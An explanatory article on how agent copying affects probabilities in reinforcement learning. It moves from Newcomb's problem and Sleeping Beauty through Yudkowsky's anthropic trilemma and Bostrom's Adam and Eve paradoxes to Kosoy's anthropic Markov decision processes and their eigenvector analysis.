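# When an agent can be copied: how probabilities in reinforcement learning come to depend on later actions

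## Learning agents, Newcomb's problem and the question of which copy one is

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies agents that learn by trial and error how to earn reward. Its standard theory describes a single agent going through a single sequence of events. But anyone who has a software agent's files can start a second copy of it, memories included, and the two may then diverge. If an event tends to lead to copying, a larger share of the agents alive some time later will remember it than its physical probability would suggest, because the agents who experienced it have more successors. When the agents' own actions cause the copying, the probability of a past event, as a typical agent remembers it, depends on what the agents did after the event.

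This sounds like influence running backwards in time. Decision theorists have argued since 1969 about a similar puzzle, Newcomb's problem, and philosophers have written separately about what people should believe when they do not know which of several copies they are.

### A bird and its levers

*An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism*, a primer that prepares readers for a newer theory of learning in which hypotheses are sets of probability distributions, illustrates the standard theory with a bird in front of three levers. At each step the bird performs an action (it steps on a lever) and receives an observation (seeds or no seeds). Its history is everything it has done and observed so far. A policy is a rule that gives the bird's action, or the probability of each action, for every possible history. Two examples are "always use lever 3" and "toss a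 coin at the start, and after that mostly use whichever lever has given seeds most often".

The reward is a number that depends on the observation, say 1 for seeds and 0 for none. With no fixed last step, the sum of rewards can be infinite for both good and bad policies, so theorists multiply a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The closer γ is to 1, the more weight the bird gives to later rewards.

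Suppose a lever gives seeds for certain unless it was also the last lever the bird used, in which case the chance is one half. A bird that switches levers every time earns 1 at each step, so its discounted total is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ is 0.9. A bird that always uses lever 1 earns 1 at the first step and 0.5 on average at every later one, for a discounted total of 5.5 on average. These levers form a Markov decision process, the most common model in the field. The probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state (here, the lever last used) and the present action, so the bird can forget the rest of its history without losing any reward.

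Not every environment is that simple, and in general the odds of the next observation may depend on the whole history. They may not depend on anything else, though. The probability of a two-step history is a product in which bird and world take turns:

P(a₁o₁a₂o₂) = π(a₁) · μ(o₁ | a₁) · π(a₂ | a₁o₁) · μ(o₂ | a₁o₁a₂)

Here a stands for actions, o for observations, π for the policy and μ for the environment. The μ terms condition only on past observations and actions already taken, not on what the bird will do at step three. An environment with this property is called causal. Two birds whose policies agree up to some step therefore face the same odds for everything up to that step, whatever each does next.

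Learning depends heavily on this. The bird doesn't know the odds at first and has to explore. Its performance is measured by regret, the difference between the reward the best policy would have collected and the reward the bird did collect. Exploring is worthwhile because what the bird learns about the odds stays accurate. If lever 2 gave a reward in 70 of 100 trials under some set of conditions, the bird can rely on roughly 70 percent under the same conditions later, even after it has changed its policy completely.

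In a Newcomb-like environment, the odds of an observation or reward depend on the agent's policy, including choices it has not yet made. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, gives the example of a self-driving car that, in a trial, chooses at random each day between a careful and an aggressive style. Other drivers cannot tell which style it is using, so they treat it the same on both kinds of day. The careful days go better, because the drop in accidents outweighs the slower trips. A company then puts a fleet of always-careful cars on the road. Other drivers learn that these cars never take risks and start cutting in front of them, which makes the trips longer and removes some of the safety gain. The trial measured careful driving by a car that mixed the two styles, so its figures were wrong for a car that is always careful.

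### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem is a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one, and may take either the opaque box alone or both. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast that the agent would take only that box, and left the box empty otherwise. The agent knows the setup.

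| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

One argument for taking only the opaque box compares expected rewards. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) calculates them for a predictor who is right 99 percent of the time. Taking the opaque box alone is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000. Taking both is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. By the same calculation, taking one box has the higher expected reward whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05 percent.

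The opposing argument relies on dominance, the principle that an option is right if it does better in every possible state of the world. The money is either already in the opaque box or not, and in both cases an agent who takes both boxes leaves with $1,000 more than one who takes only the opaque box.

Dominance reasoning can fail when the choice affects the probabilities of the outcomes being considered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he may as well not study. He forgets that studying changes his chance of passing. The one-boxer cannot make the same objection to dominance in Newcomb's problem, because the choice is only evidence of what the predictor did yesterday and cannot change it. The dispute is therefore about whether that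 kind of evidence should count in a decision.

Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* defines evidential decision theory as the view that an option's merit depends on its evidential connections to possible outcomes, and causal decision theory as the view that it depends on what the agent believes about the option's causal connections to them. The evidential theorist therefore uses the probability that the box is full *given* one-boxing, and gets the $990,000 above. The causal theorist uses the same probability q that the box is full for both options, because neither option affects whether it is. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000 × q and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × q + $1,000, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every value of q.

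The dispute between one-boxers and causal theorists remains unresolved. One-boxers point out that people who take one box end up richer. Causal theorists answer that the set-up simply rewards irrationality. Some of them concede, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that before the predictor makes the forecast, it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box, even though taking one box is irrational when the time comes to choose.

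That concession suggests another approach, in which the agent chooses the best policy in advance and then carries it out. The agent compares whole policies by their expected payoff, taking into account everything that depends on the policy, including the forecast.

Bell and colleagues have a version with small numbers in which this comparison is easy to follow. The predictor knows the policy, meaning the probability p with which the agent takes one box, and fills the opaque box with that same probability. A full opaque box is worth 10 and the transparent box 5. One-boxing then earns 10p on average and two-boxing earns 5 + 10p, so under any fixed policy two-boxing is better by 5. But the policy as a whole earns

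p × 10p + (1 − p) × (5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p,

which grows with p and reaches its maximum of 10 when the agent always takes one box.

It matters here that the predictor responds to the policy. Bell and colleagues note that an ordinary Markov decision process is enough if the predictor forecasts the action itself with some fixed accuracy and the agent cannot randomise in a way the predictor can't foresee. The reward probabilities then depend only on the action. Bell and colleagues think the policy version is more realistic for AI, because someone who knows a program's source code can know the probability of each action without knowing the outcome of each random draw.

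Newcomb's problem also has a version without a predictor. Two psychological twins, who think alike and know it, play a Prisoner's Dilemma in separate rooms. Each does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate. For each twin, the other's choice corresponds to the contents of the opaque box, because it is correlated with the twin's own choice but the twin cannot influence it. Two copies of one program, given the same inputs, are about as close to psychological twins as anything could be. An agent that follows logical decision theory, which the Alignment Forum article *Newcomb's Problem* describes, takes one box because it decides as though it were choosing the output of its decision algorithm everywhere the algorithm runs.

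### Not knowing which copy one is

Copies raise a further difficulty that the twins do not have. Each twin knows which room is theirs. A fresh copy may not.

A self-locating belief is a belief about one's own place in the world rather than about what the world is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) recounts David Lewis's example of two gods, one on the tallest mountain and one on the coldest, who know every fact about their world but not which of the two they are. Lewis reasoned that a god who found out would learn something, even though he already knew every fact about the world. A self-locating probability measures this kind of uncertainty. Many people find it easy to assign such probabilities in cases of plain duplication. Elga (2004), in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, argues that a man who learns that someone has made an exact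 duplicate of him should think he is equally likely to be the duplicate or the original.

Assigning probabilities is harder when the number of copies depends on chance. The standard case is Sleeping Beauty, which *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga, 2000) brought to wide attention. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. After heads, they wake her once, on Monday. After tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget that waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows the arrangement, but on waking she cannot tell which day it is. How confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

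Halfers answer 1/2. They argue that Beauty already knew the coin was fair and that she would wake up whatever happened, so she learns nothing about the coin when she wakes.

Thirders answer 1/3 because, over many repetitions, only a third of all wakings follow heads. Elga also argues for 1/3 without using repetitions. If Beauty learned that the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to favour Monday over Tuesday, so "tails and Monday" and "tails and Tuesday" are equally likely. The researchers need the result only for Tuesday, so they could just as well toss the coin on Monday night. If Beauty then learned that it was Monday, the toss would still lie ahead, and she should give heads 1/2. So "heads and Monday" is as likely as "tails and Monday". Since the three probabilities are equal and add up to 1, each is 1/3.

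Both answers have consequences that are hard to accept. On the thirder's view, Beauty's confidence in heads drops from 1/2 on Sunday to 1/3 on Monday, although she has learned nothing she did not expect to learn. Elga accepts this and explains that Beauty's position in time has become relevant to the question, which it was not before. A halfer who follows the usual rules of probability must raise her confidence in heads to 2/3 when she hears that it is Monday, even if the coin has not yet been tossed.

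The two answers rest on two general principles. Under the self-sampling assumption, an observer reasons as a random member of their reference class, the observers among whom they count themselves. This is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's formulation, as quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Anthropic Bias*. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) explains that each possible world keeps its ordinary probability, which the observers in that world share equally. Under the self-indication assumption, an observer reasons instead as a random draw from all the observers who might exist, for all they know. Each possible observer is given the full probability of their world, and the results are then rescaled to add up to 1.

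| | Heads, Monday | Tails, Monday | Tails, Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling assumption | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Self-indication assumption | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The same weights arise without the drug or the calendar. In the incubator version, which Armstrong also treats, no Beauty exists beforehand. A machine creates one person after heads and two identical people in separate rooms after tails. The gap between self-sampling and self-indication widens as the number of copies grows. With ten people after tails, the probability of heads stays at 1/2 under self-sampling and falls to 1/11 under self-indication.

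Philosophers still disagree about which assumption is right. Ackermans (2024), in *Sleeping Beauty*, describes two decades of heated debate and offers another argument for 1/3, meant to withstand every earlier reply from defenders of 1/2. Counting frequencies does not settle the question because, as Armstrong observes, counting wakings gives 1/3 and counting experiments gives 1/2. He concludes that probability is the wrong tool here and that one should look for the right decision directly.

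His reason is partly that the two disputes, over boxes and over wakings, are hard to separate. Suppose Beauty can buy a ticket at each waking that pays $1 if the coin landed tails, and she cares about her total winnings. A causal theorist who uses self-indication assigns tails a probability of 2/3 and pays up to 67 cents. An evidential theorist who uses self-sampling assigns tails only 1/2, but believes that if she buys now she also buys at the other waking, so after tails she collects twice. At a price of x dollars, her expected profit is ½ × 2(1 − x) − ½ × x, which is zero when x is 2/3, so she also pays up to 67 cents and her bets alone don't distinguish her from the causal theorist.

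In all of these cases, somebody else controls the copying. The researchers decide how many times Beauty wakes after tails, whatever she does, and the incubator's design determines how many people it creates after tails. Suppose instead that an agent sees a fair coin land and, only if it lands heads, does something that leads to more copies of itself. Over many such tosses, most of the agents who remember a toss will remember heads. If the agent did this only after tails, most would remember tails, even though the coin is fair and lands before the agent acts. Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in the mathematical theory of learning agents, has studied populations of robots that learn as the bird does, to see whether the odds of what agents have already seen can depend on their later actions when those actions affect copying.

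## The copied lottery winner, and Adam and Eve

In two puzzles that long predate Kosoy's robots, people seem to change the odds of a chance event by making plans about future copies or children. The event is a lottery drawing in one puzzle and, in the other, a conception, the path of a deer or the order of a deck of cards.

### Winning by copying the winner

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009), in *The Anthropic Trilemma*, imagines a person who exists as a computer program, so that a computer can stop, copy and restart her. She buys a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-billion chance of winning and suspends herself just before the drawing. If the ticket wins, the computer makes a trillion copies of her, runs them for ten seconds so that they see they have won, merges them back into one and lets that one carry on. If the ticket loses, the computer restarts her. Merging is easy if the copies have stayed identical,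 because the computer only has to check that they match bit for bit and keep one.

Suppose a trillion copies have a trillion times as much experience as one person. Winning then has a weight of 10¹² × 10⁻⁹ = 1,000 and losing has a weight of about 1, so she should be 99.9 percent confident that she will wake up and learn that she has won. She won't feel the merger ten seconds later, since no copy can tell how many others are running. It looks as though she can make herself a lottery winner by using some computing time.

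Part of this is ordinary arithmetic. In a smaller version, suppose 1,000 gamblers hold one ticket each, exactly one ticket wins, and the winner becomes 10,000 people. With 999 losers, there are now 10,999 people, and 10,000 of them (91 percent) remember winning, although each ticket's odds were 1 in 1,000. The copying had no effect on the drawing. If each loser also became 10,000 people, the share of winners would return to 1 in 1,000, because the bias comes entirely from copying winners and losers differently.

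The two assumptions disagree when there is a lone gambler instead of a crowd. With the same ticket, she becomes either one loser or 10,000 winners, never both. If she wakes after the drawing and has not yet seen the result, self-sampling among the people then alive leaves her probability of having won at 1 in 1,000. Under self-indication, winning has a weight of 0.001 × 10,000 = 10 and losing has a weight of 0.999, so her probability of having won is again 91 percent. Yudkowsky stipulates a quantum lottery so that every ticket wins somewhere. If all outcomes of a quantum event happen, each in its own branch of the universe, his gambler is in the same position as the crowd, and the two assumptions agree.

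### Five ways out

Yudkowsky lists five responses and finds a problem with each. One is to accept that the trick works. People could then steer their own future experience towards whatever outcome they liked, and nobody else could detect it. He compares this to psychic powers.

Nick Bostrom, when Yudkowsky put the problem to him, suggested that the gambler should expect to have won after five seconds and to have lost after fifteen. These are the answers that a head count gives. In the crowd version, 91 percent of people are winners before the merger and 0.1 percent are winners after it. The difficulty is that winners stay winners and losers stay losers, so the usual rule for combining probabilities gives

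P(win at 15 s) = 1 × P(win at 5 s) + 0 × P(loss at 5 s) = 0.91

and not 0.001. As head counts the two figures don't conflict, because 10,000 winners turn into one and most of the people in the first count have no separate successor in the second. They conflict only when both are supposed to describe what one person should expect to happen to her.

That suggests giving up the idea that there is such a person. On this view, five seconds from now there will be an Eliezer Yudkowsky and a Britney Spears, and it makes no sense to say that the present Yudkowsky will be one of them and not the other. Selfishness also makes no sense, and a selfish man could jump off a cliff without fear because somebody else would hit the ground. Yudkowsky can't bring himself to believe this. In the discussion after *The Anthropic Trilemma*, he added that even if he resolved to count only lottery winners as his future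 selves, he would still wake up the next day, look at the losing numbers and wonder what had gone wrong.

Another response is to deny that extra copies add any weight. Yudkowsky objects that this makes it hard to explain why we should expect to be ordinary people and not Boltzmann brains, which form by chance out of random matter, complete with false memories. A large enough universe contains at least one instance of every possible experience, including theirs, and on this view the number of instances doesn't count. The response may also fail to stop the trick, because the computer could show each copy a slightly different scene, making them a trillion different people for a while, and then make them forget the difference before merging them.

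The last response draws on quantum physics, where a quantity called measure fixes the probabilities of outcomes. When a quantum state splits into a trillion branches, its measure is divided among them, and the total stays the same when they merge. A gambler who copied herself this way would have the same one-in-a-billion odds throughout. But Yudkowsky does not see what the corresponding rule would be for computers, where the number of processors that run a person can rise and fall.

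Armstrong prefers to look for the right decision directly, and he does so for this puzzle in *Revisiting the anthropic trilemma I* (2011). He would not give up a chocolate bar now so that one of his copies gets two bars if he wins, because he values that promise at only two million-trillionths of a bar (the odds of winning are one in a million, and there are a trillion copies). He concludes that he does not anticipate winning through the trick. He gets that figure because he divides the value of a win among the copies. Someone who added up the copies' enjoyment instead would value two bars for every copy at 2 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁶, or two million bars, and would bet eagerly. So we can't use the bets to work out how much copies count until we have decided how much to care about them.

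A commenter who had been thinking about copying and probability since 1997 went further and concluded that agents who can copy and merge themselves should make decisions without any probabilities of this kind. He also saw a problem with this conclusion. Suppose you face torture in an hour and can make many copies of yourself who will escape it. Whether you should make them seems to depend on whether they make you less likely to experience the torture, which is the kind of probability he wanted to abandon. The puzzle remains open, although Kosoy claims that infra-Bayesianism, the theory of learning with sets of distributions, resolves it.

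### The first two people

In Bostrom's own cases, by contrast, people know they came first and reason about how many will come after. *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption*, a chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias*, begins with Adam and Eve, who know that they are the only people so far and that having a child would lead to billions of descendants. A serpent tells them not to worry about pregnancy. It argues that if Eve conceives, they will have been the first two of billions of people, which would be an extraordinary coincidence, whereas there is no coincidence if she doesn't.

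Say that a child would bring the total to 2 billion people, and that conception is otherwise as likely as not. Let everyone who ever lives belong to the reference class. Under self-sampling, the probability of being among the first two is 1 if there is no child and 2 in 2 billion, or 10⁻⁹, if there is one. Bayes' theorem then gives

P(child | among the first two) = (½ × 10⁻⁹) ÷ (½ × 10⁻⁹ + ½ × 1) ≈ 10⁻⁹

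So Eve should regard the risk of pregnancy as about one in a billion, and no amount of medical data about conception would make a practical difference.

In the next case, which Bostrom calls Lazy Adam, the couple have a foolproof way of producing a child. Adam is tired of hunting, so they firmly resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. The ordinary chance of such a deer is 1 in 10,000, but the population will be two if the deer appears and 2 billion if it doesn't. The weights are 10⁻⁴ × 1 for a deer and 0.9999 × 10⁻⁹ for no deer, which makes the deer about 100,000 times as likely as its absence. The ordinary chance of a deer on ten mornings in a row is 1 in 10⁴⁰, and Bostrom calculates that Adam would have to intend about 10⁴⁰ offspring to make that more likely than not.

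The event can even be in the past. Adam shuffles a deck of cards, and later that morning Eve decides she wants the top card to be the queen of spades. The couple resolve to have a child unless it is. By the same calculation, the chance that the queen is on top goes from 1 in 52 to about 20 million to one in favour, even though Adam had finished shuffling before Eve thought of the plan.

Self-indication removes all of these results. Before Adam takes his own position into account, it gives a world of 2 billion people a billion times the weight per unit of probability that it gives a world of two people. Learning that he is among the first two divides that weight by a billion again. For the deer, the calculation is

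deer : no deer = 10⁻⁴ × 2 × 1 : 0.9999 × (2 × 10⁹) × 10⁻⁹ = 1 : 9,999

which is the ordinary chance of 1 in 10,000. Bostrom (2001), in *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*, works through the same cancellation for the incubator, with one person after tails and a hundred after heads. A person who uses self-indication begins with a probability of 100/101 for heads and drops to 1/2 on learning that she is in the first cell. A person who uses self-sampling begins with 1/2 and drops to 1/101.

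Bostrom thinks this remedy has consequences too implausible to accept. He imagines physicists about to run a cheap experiment to decide between two equally well-supported theories of the universe, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. A philosopher who accepts self-indication tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times more likely to be true. Bostrom calls this philosopher presumptuous, but can't find a relevant difference between the philosopher and the person in the incubator. In *The Doomsday argument and the self-indication assumption*, Bostrom and Ćirković (2003) reject Ken Olum's defence of self-indication. Olum had used self-indication against the doomsday argument, which claims that humanity will probably end sooner than we think, because otherwise we would be living surprisingly early in its history.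 Bostrom and Ćirković add that one can reject both self-indication and the doomsday argument. Bostrom himself proposes letting the reference class vary, so that Adam need not think of himself as a random draw from all his possible descendants.

### An indication without a cause

If Adam can expect a deer whenever he makes the resolution, and no deer otherwise, he appears to have power over deer. Bostrom replies that the argument shows only what Adam has reason to believe. Someone outside the reference class who knew the same facts about the world would still put the chance of a deer at 1 in 10,000. If Adam had actually carried out his plan, there would almost certainly have been no deer, and his expectation would have been reasonable but wrong. To support this, Bostrom uses a simplified version of David Lewis's theory of what would have happened if things had gone differently. On this theory,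 we consider the possible world most like ours in which Adam makes his resolution. That world has our laws of nature and the same deer in the same places, and none of them passes the cave.

Adam's resolution therefore indicates to him that a deer will come, just as a falling barometer indicates rain without causing it. He can't correct himself by adopting our point of view, because he doesn't know, as we do, that many people were born after him. If he knew, he would be certain that his plan had failed, since those descendants exist only if no deer came.

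To the objection that self-sampling misleads Adam, Bostrom answers that any method of reasoning from probabilities will mislead some people in unusual positions. If a hundred prisoners are held in ninety cells that are blue on the outside and ten that are red, and each bets that their own cell is blue, ten of them lose, but the method isn't at fault. The comparison is weaker than it looks, as Bostrom partly concedes, because the number of prisoners is fixed, whereas Adam's case involves two hypotheses about how many people there will be. It is less clear how to score a method across possible worlds of different sizes.

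Bostrom also has a version of Adam and Eve that people might one day be able to carry out. In the year 2100, an all-powerful and very stable world government called UN++ learns that a series of gamma-ray bursts may damage human settlements. Each burst has a 90 percent chance of happening. UN++ resolves that for every burst that does happen, it will build enough space colonies to multiply the total number of humans who ever live by some factor m. If m = 1,000, the outcome without a given burst has a weight of 0.1 and the outcome with it has a weight of 0.9 ÷ 1,000 = 0.0009, so under self-sampling the burst has a 99.1 percent chance of not happening. The chance that none of 100 bursts happens is 0.991¹⁰⁰, or about 41 percent, so UN++ would need a larger factor to be confident of avoiding them all. Under self-indication, the larger population also multiplies the weight of a burst by 1,000, which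 cancels the division by 1,000 and leaves each burst as likely as before.

A critic could object that we have the power to found such a government, so if founding it would stop gamma-ray bursts, we already have the power to stop them, which is absurd. Bostrom answers that a high probability of no bursts *given* that we adopt the plan does not imply that there would have been no bursts *if* we had adopted it. He adds that anyone who accepts self-sampling should think it astronomically unlikely that we will ever be in a position to try, because that would require either a series of strange coincidences or our being among the very first of an enormous number of people.

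Whether UN++ should adopt the plan is a separate question, which closely resembles Newcomb's problem. The evidential theorist adopts it if the bursts are bad enough, because adopting it is good evidence that they won't come. The causal theorist sees no point in it, unless she thinks a long enough run of coincidences between the list and what happens in the sky would itself amount to causation. On that view, UN++ has power over the bursts only if it adopts the plan, so it has reason to adopt the plan if it expects to, and reason not to if it expects not to. Bostrom calls this a somewhat degenerate decision problem.

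John Leslie, a philosopher who has defended the doomsday argument, does not accept that Eve should dismiss the risk of pregnancy. Bostrom reports that Leslie thinks the reasoning works smoothly only if the world is deterministic, or if the relevant part of the future is as good as settled, and that our world is indeterministic. Bostrom disagrees that this matters, and adds that we can still judge self-sampling by what it would imply if we knew the world was deterministic. The card trick seems to me the better reply, because the top card is already settled when Eve makes her plan.

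In a 2001 paper, Milan Ćirković raised a different doubt, that Adam could hardly be certain enough of his situation for the argument to work. Bostrom responds that he suspects more realistic numbers would make the shifts smaller without removing them. A rough calculation supports both points. If Adam allows a 1 percent chance that no descendants will follow even if no deer comes, "no deer and no descendants" has a weight of 0.9999 × 0.01, or about 0.01, compared with 0.0001 for a deer. His confidence in the deer then falls from 99.999 percent to about 1 percent, which is too low for him to give up hunting but still a hundred times the ordinary chance.

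### Early people and late people

In the lottery, copying the winner made winning look common, while in Eden the prospect of many descendants made the event that would produce them look unlikely. The two effects are easiest to compare in a case where nobody ever lives except one gambler, who has a 1-in-1,000 chance of winning and will become 10,000 people if she wins.

| Whose probability of a win | Weight of winning | Weight of losing | Result |
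|---|---|---|---|
| The ticket's physical odds | 0.001 | 0.999 | 1 in 1,000 |
| The gambler before the drawing, self-sampling | 0.001 × 1/10,000 | 0.999 | about 1 in 10 million |
| The gambler before the drawing, self-indication | 0.001 × 10,000 × 1/10,000 | 0.999 | 1 in 1,000 |
| A random person alive afterwards, over many such lotteries | 0.001 × 10,000 | 0.999 | 91% |

Before the drawing, the gambler knows that she is the first. Under self-sampling, being first is 10,000 times less likely if she is about to win than if she is about to lose, so she divides the weight of winning by 10,000. The adjustment goes the other way for a person chosen at random from everyone alive after many such lotteries, who doesn't know whether she was first. Each win has put 10,000 people into the pool and each loss only one, so choosing at random multiplies the weight of winning by 10,000. Self-indication applies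 both factors to the early gambler, so they cancel and leave the ticket's ordinary odds.

The early gambler's 1 in 10 million also requires more assumptions than the late figure of 91 percent. It depends on self-sampling and on a reference class that includes people who may never exist, and Bostrom looks for a way to avoid such conclusions. The 91 percent is a head count, which anyone could check by asking the people in the pool what they remember. Kosoy's robots are late observers, because in her model she draws a robot at random from the population alive at a given time and looks at the history it remembers.

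## Robots that multiply without choosing

Kosoy's robots all run the same learning program, and each remembers its own actions and observations. The world determines what the robots observe, and it can also copy them. Kosoy calls this setting anthropic reinforcement learning.

The average robot is one drawn at random from all the robots alive at a given time, together with the history it remembers. Suppose a robot has a physical chance of 1 in 10 of observing c at each step, and any robot that observes c becomes ten robots. Out of 100 robots, about 10 observe c and become 100, while the other 90 stay as they are. A robot drawn from the resulting 190 has a 53 percent chance of remembering c. The same thing happens at every later step, so c makes up about 53 percent of the average robot's history once that history is long. If the robot estimates probabilities by counting its past observations,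 it will conclude that c is more likely than not.

That estimate is wrong about the physics, but it converges to a fixed number. Convergence is less obvious when a robot's state affects how many successors it has, and Kosoy built a model to study that case.

### From one successor to many

In an ordinary Markov decision process, an action leads to one next state. An anthropic Markov decision process, or AMDP, also has finite sets of states and actions, but an action leads to a random collection of successors, each in its own state. One possible outcome is "two robots in s0 and one in s1". The transition kernel, the function that gives the odds of each outcome, changes as follows:

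ordinary process: T : A × S → Δ(S)

AMDP: T : A × S → Δ(ℕ^S)

A is the set of actions, S is the set of states, and Δ(X) is the set of probability distributions over X. An element of ℕ^S lists how many successors are in each state. Kosoy first let the kernel return a string of states and then switched to counts, because the order of the robots doesn't matter. An ordinary process is the special case in which the counts always add up to one.

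Every successor inherits its predecessor's memory and adds its own state to it. Kosoy calls the rewards "selfish", meaning that a robot's score is the discounted sum of rewards along its own remembered history. A policy is good if a robot drawn from a late population has a high expected score. She describes the AMDP as a toy model, and it leaves out some possibilities that the wider setting allows, such as a world that erases part of a robot's memory.

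Computer scientists use a model with nearly the same kernel. *Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Branching Markov Decision Processes* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a large computing job that takes 8 hours on the main server. A controller can instead spend an hour splitting it into three smaller tasks, each of which takes 1.6 hours on a reliable server, for a total of 1 + 3 × 1.6 = 5.8 hours. An unreliable server takes an hour per attempt but fails 40 percent of the time, so the expected total with that server is 1 + 3 × (1 ÷ 0.6) = 6 hours. The best choice is to split the job and use the reliable server.

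Hahn and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, an adapted version of a standard learning method finds the controller's best strategy even when the controller doesn't start out knowing the odds. This doesn't solve the robots' problem, because the controller is not one of the tasks. It sees every task split and every server fail, so it can measure the physical odds by counting. A robot in an AMDP chooses its own actions and remembers only one line of descent. The aims also differ, since the controller adds up the costs of all the tasks, whereas Kosoy scores one robot's history.

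### The two-state chain

Kosoy's simplest example has two states and only one action, so the robots have nothing to decide. A robot in state s0 becomes one robot in s1. A robot in s1 becomes two robots, one in s0 and one in s1. Nothing is random, and the population starts with a single robot in s0.

After one step there is one robot, which remembers s0 s1. After two steps there are two, with the histories s0 s1 s0 and s0 s1 s1. At the third step the robot in s0 has one successor and the robot in s1 has two, which makes three robots:

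- s0 s1 s0 s1
- s0 s1 s1 s0
- s0 s1 s1 s1

Two of the three robots now remember a history that began s0 s1 s1, up from one of two a step earlier. This share keeps changing as the population grows.

| Step | Robots in s0 | Robots in s1 | All robots | Histories that begin s0 s1 s1 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 = 0.500 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2/3 = 0.667 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 3/5 = 0.600 |
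| 5 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 5/8 = 0.625 |
| 6 | 5 | 8 | 13 | 8 | 8/13 = 0.615 |

The totals are Fibonacci numbers, each the sum of the two before it. The share converges to 1 divided by the golden ratio, about 0.618, alternating above and below it.

A Bayesian learner starts with a set of hypotheses, gives each a probability and revises these as it observes more. In the standard theory, a hypothesis is a causal environment, and it assigns one probability to every history. The probability of a short history must equal the total probability of all the ways it can continue. Here that means

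P(s0 s1 s1) = P(s0 s1 s1 s0) + P(s0 s1 s1 s1)

The left side has to be 1/2 to match the average robot at step 2, but each term on the right has to be 1/3 to match the average robot at step 3, for a total of 2/3. No single distribution over histories can match both averages. The events of the first two steps are over by step 3, but robots with different memories of them have multiplied at different rates.

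A commenter on Kosoy's proposal suggested treating each robot's whole memory as part of its state, so that an ordinary calculation could follow the population from one memory state to the next. This calculation gives the same shares, 1/2 at step 2 and 2/3 at step 3. Kosoy replied that the robots in her model already remember their histories. She was asking whether there is a hypothesis in the standard form that a robot drawn late enough will have learned with high probability. If the apparent odds kept shifting, the world might always look too complicated for the robot to have learned yet.

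### A lineage followed forwards

This chain has a consistent distribution, but it describes a different robot, the one reached by starting with the first robot and tossing a fair coin at each split to decide which successor to follow. The probability that this path begins s0 s1 s1 is 1/2 however long one follows it, because later splits can't affect the first toss.

Cheek and Johnston (2022), in *Ancestral reproductive bias in branching processes*, prove a general formula that relates such a path to the ancestry of an individual drawn at random from the final population. Each history's probability on the forward path is multiplied by the number of successors at every split along the way and divided by the final population. At step 3 of Kosoy's chain this gives

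| History | Forward probability | Product of successor numbers | Share of the three robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 s1 s0 s1 | 1/2 | 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 | 1/2 × 2 ÷ 3 = 1/3 |
| s0 s1 s1 s0 | 1/4 | 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 | 1/4 × 4 ÷ 3 = 1/3 |
| s0 s1 s1 s1 | 1/4 | 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 | 1/4 × 4 ÷ 3 = 1/3 |

The coin tosses make histories with many splits unlikely, but the multiplication of robots cancels this effect. Someone who thinks of personal survival as a path through the copies may prefer the forward probabilities, though these depend on the assumption that one is equally likely to become either successor. The last column is the right one for Kosoy's question, which is about what the robots remember.

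### Counting descendants with an eigenvector

Kosoy first offered the two-state chain as a case that no Bayesian hypothesis could describe. In the same comment, she noticed that the ratio of the two kinds of history approaches a fixed value, and wondered whether this happens fast enough for learning. She later corrected herself. An ordinary description does become right in the limit for this chain, and for any chain that has finitely many states, involves no choices, and allows every state to eventually lead to every other.

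To find it, write down the expected number of successors of each kind. In the two-state chain these are

| | Successors in s0 | Successors in s1 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot in s0 | 0 | 1 |
| Robot in s1 | 1 | 1 |

Next, look for a positive number η for each state such that adding up the η of a robot's successors always gives the robot's own η times a fixed growth factor λ. The list of these numbers is an eigenvector of the table. The Perron–Frobenius theorem, a standard result about tables of non-negative numbers, guarantees that a chain of this kind has exactly one such list with all its entries positive, apart from the choice of scale. The conditions here are

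λ × η(s0) = η(s1)

λ × η(s1) = η(s0) + η(s1)

If η(s0) = 1, then η(s1) = λ and the second line becomes λ² = 1 + λ. The positive solution is λ ≈ 1.618, so η(s1) ≈ 1.618 and the population grows by a factor of about 1.618 per step in the long run.

The eigenvector measures how many descendants a robot will have much later, compared with robots in other states. After one to five steps, a robot in s0 has 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 descendants, and a robot in s1 has 2, 3, 5, 8 and 13. The robot in s1 always has as many descendants as the robot in s0 will have one step later, and the ratio of their counts approaches 1.618.

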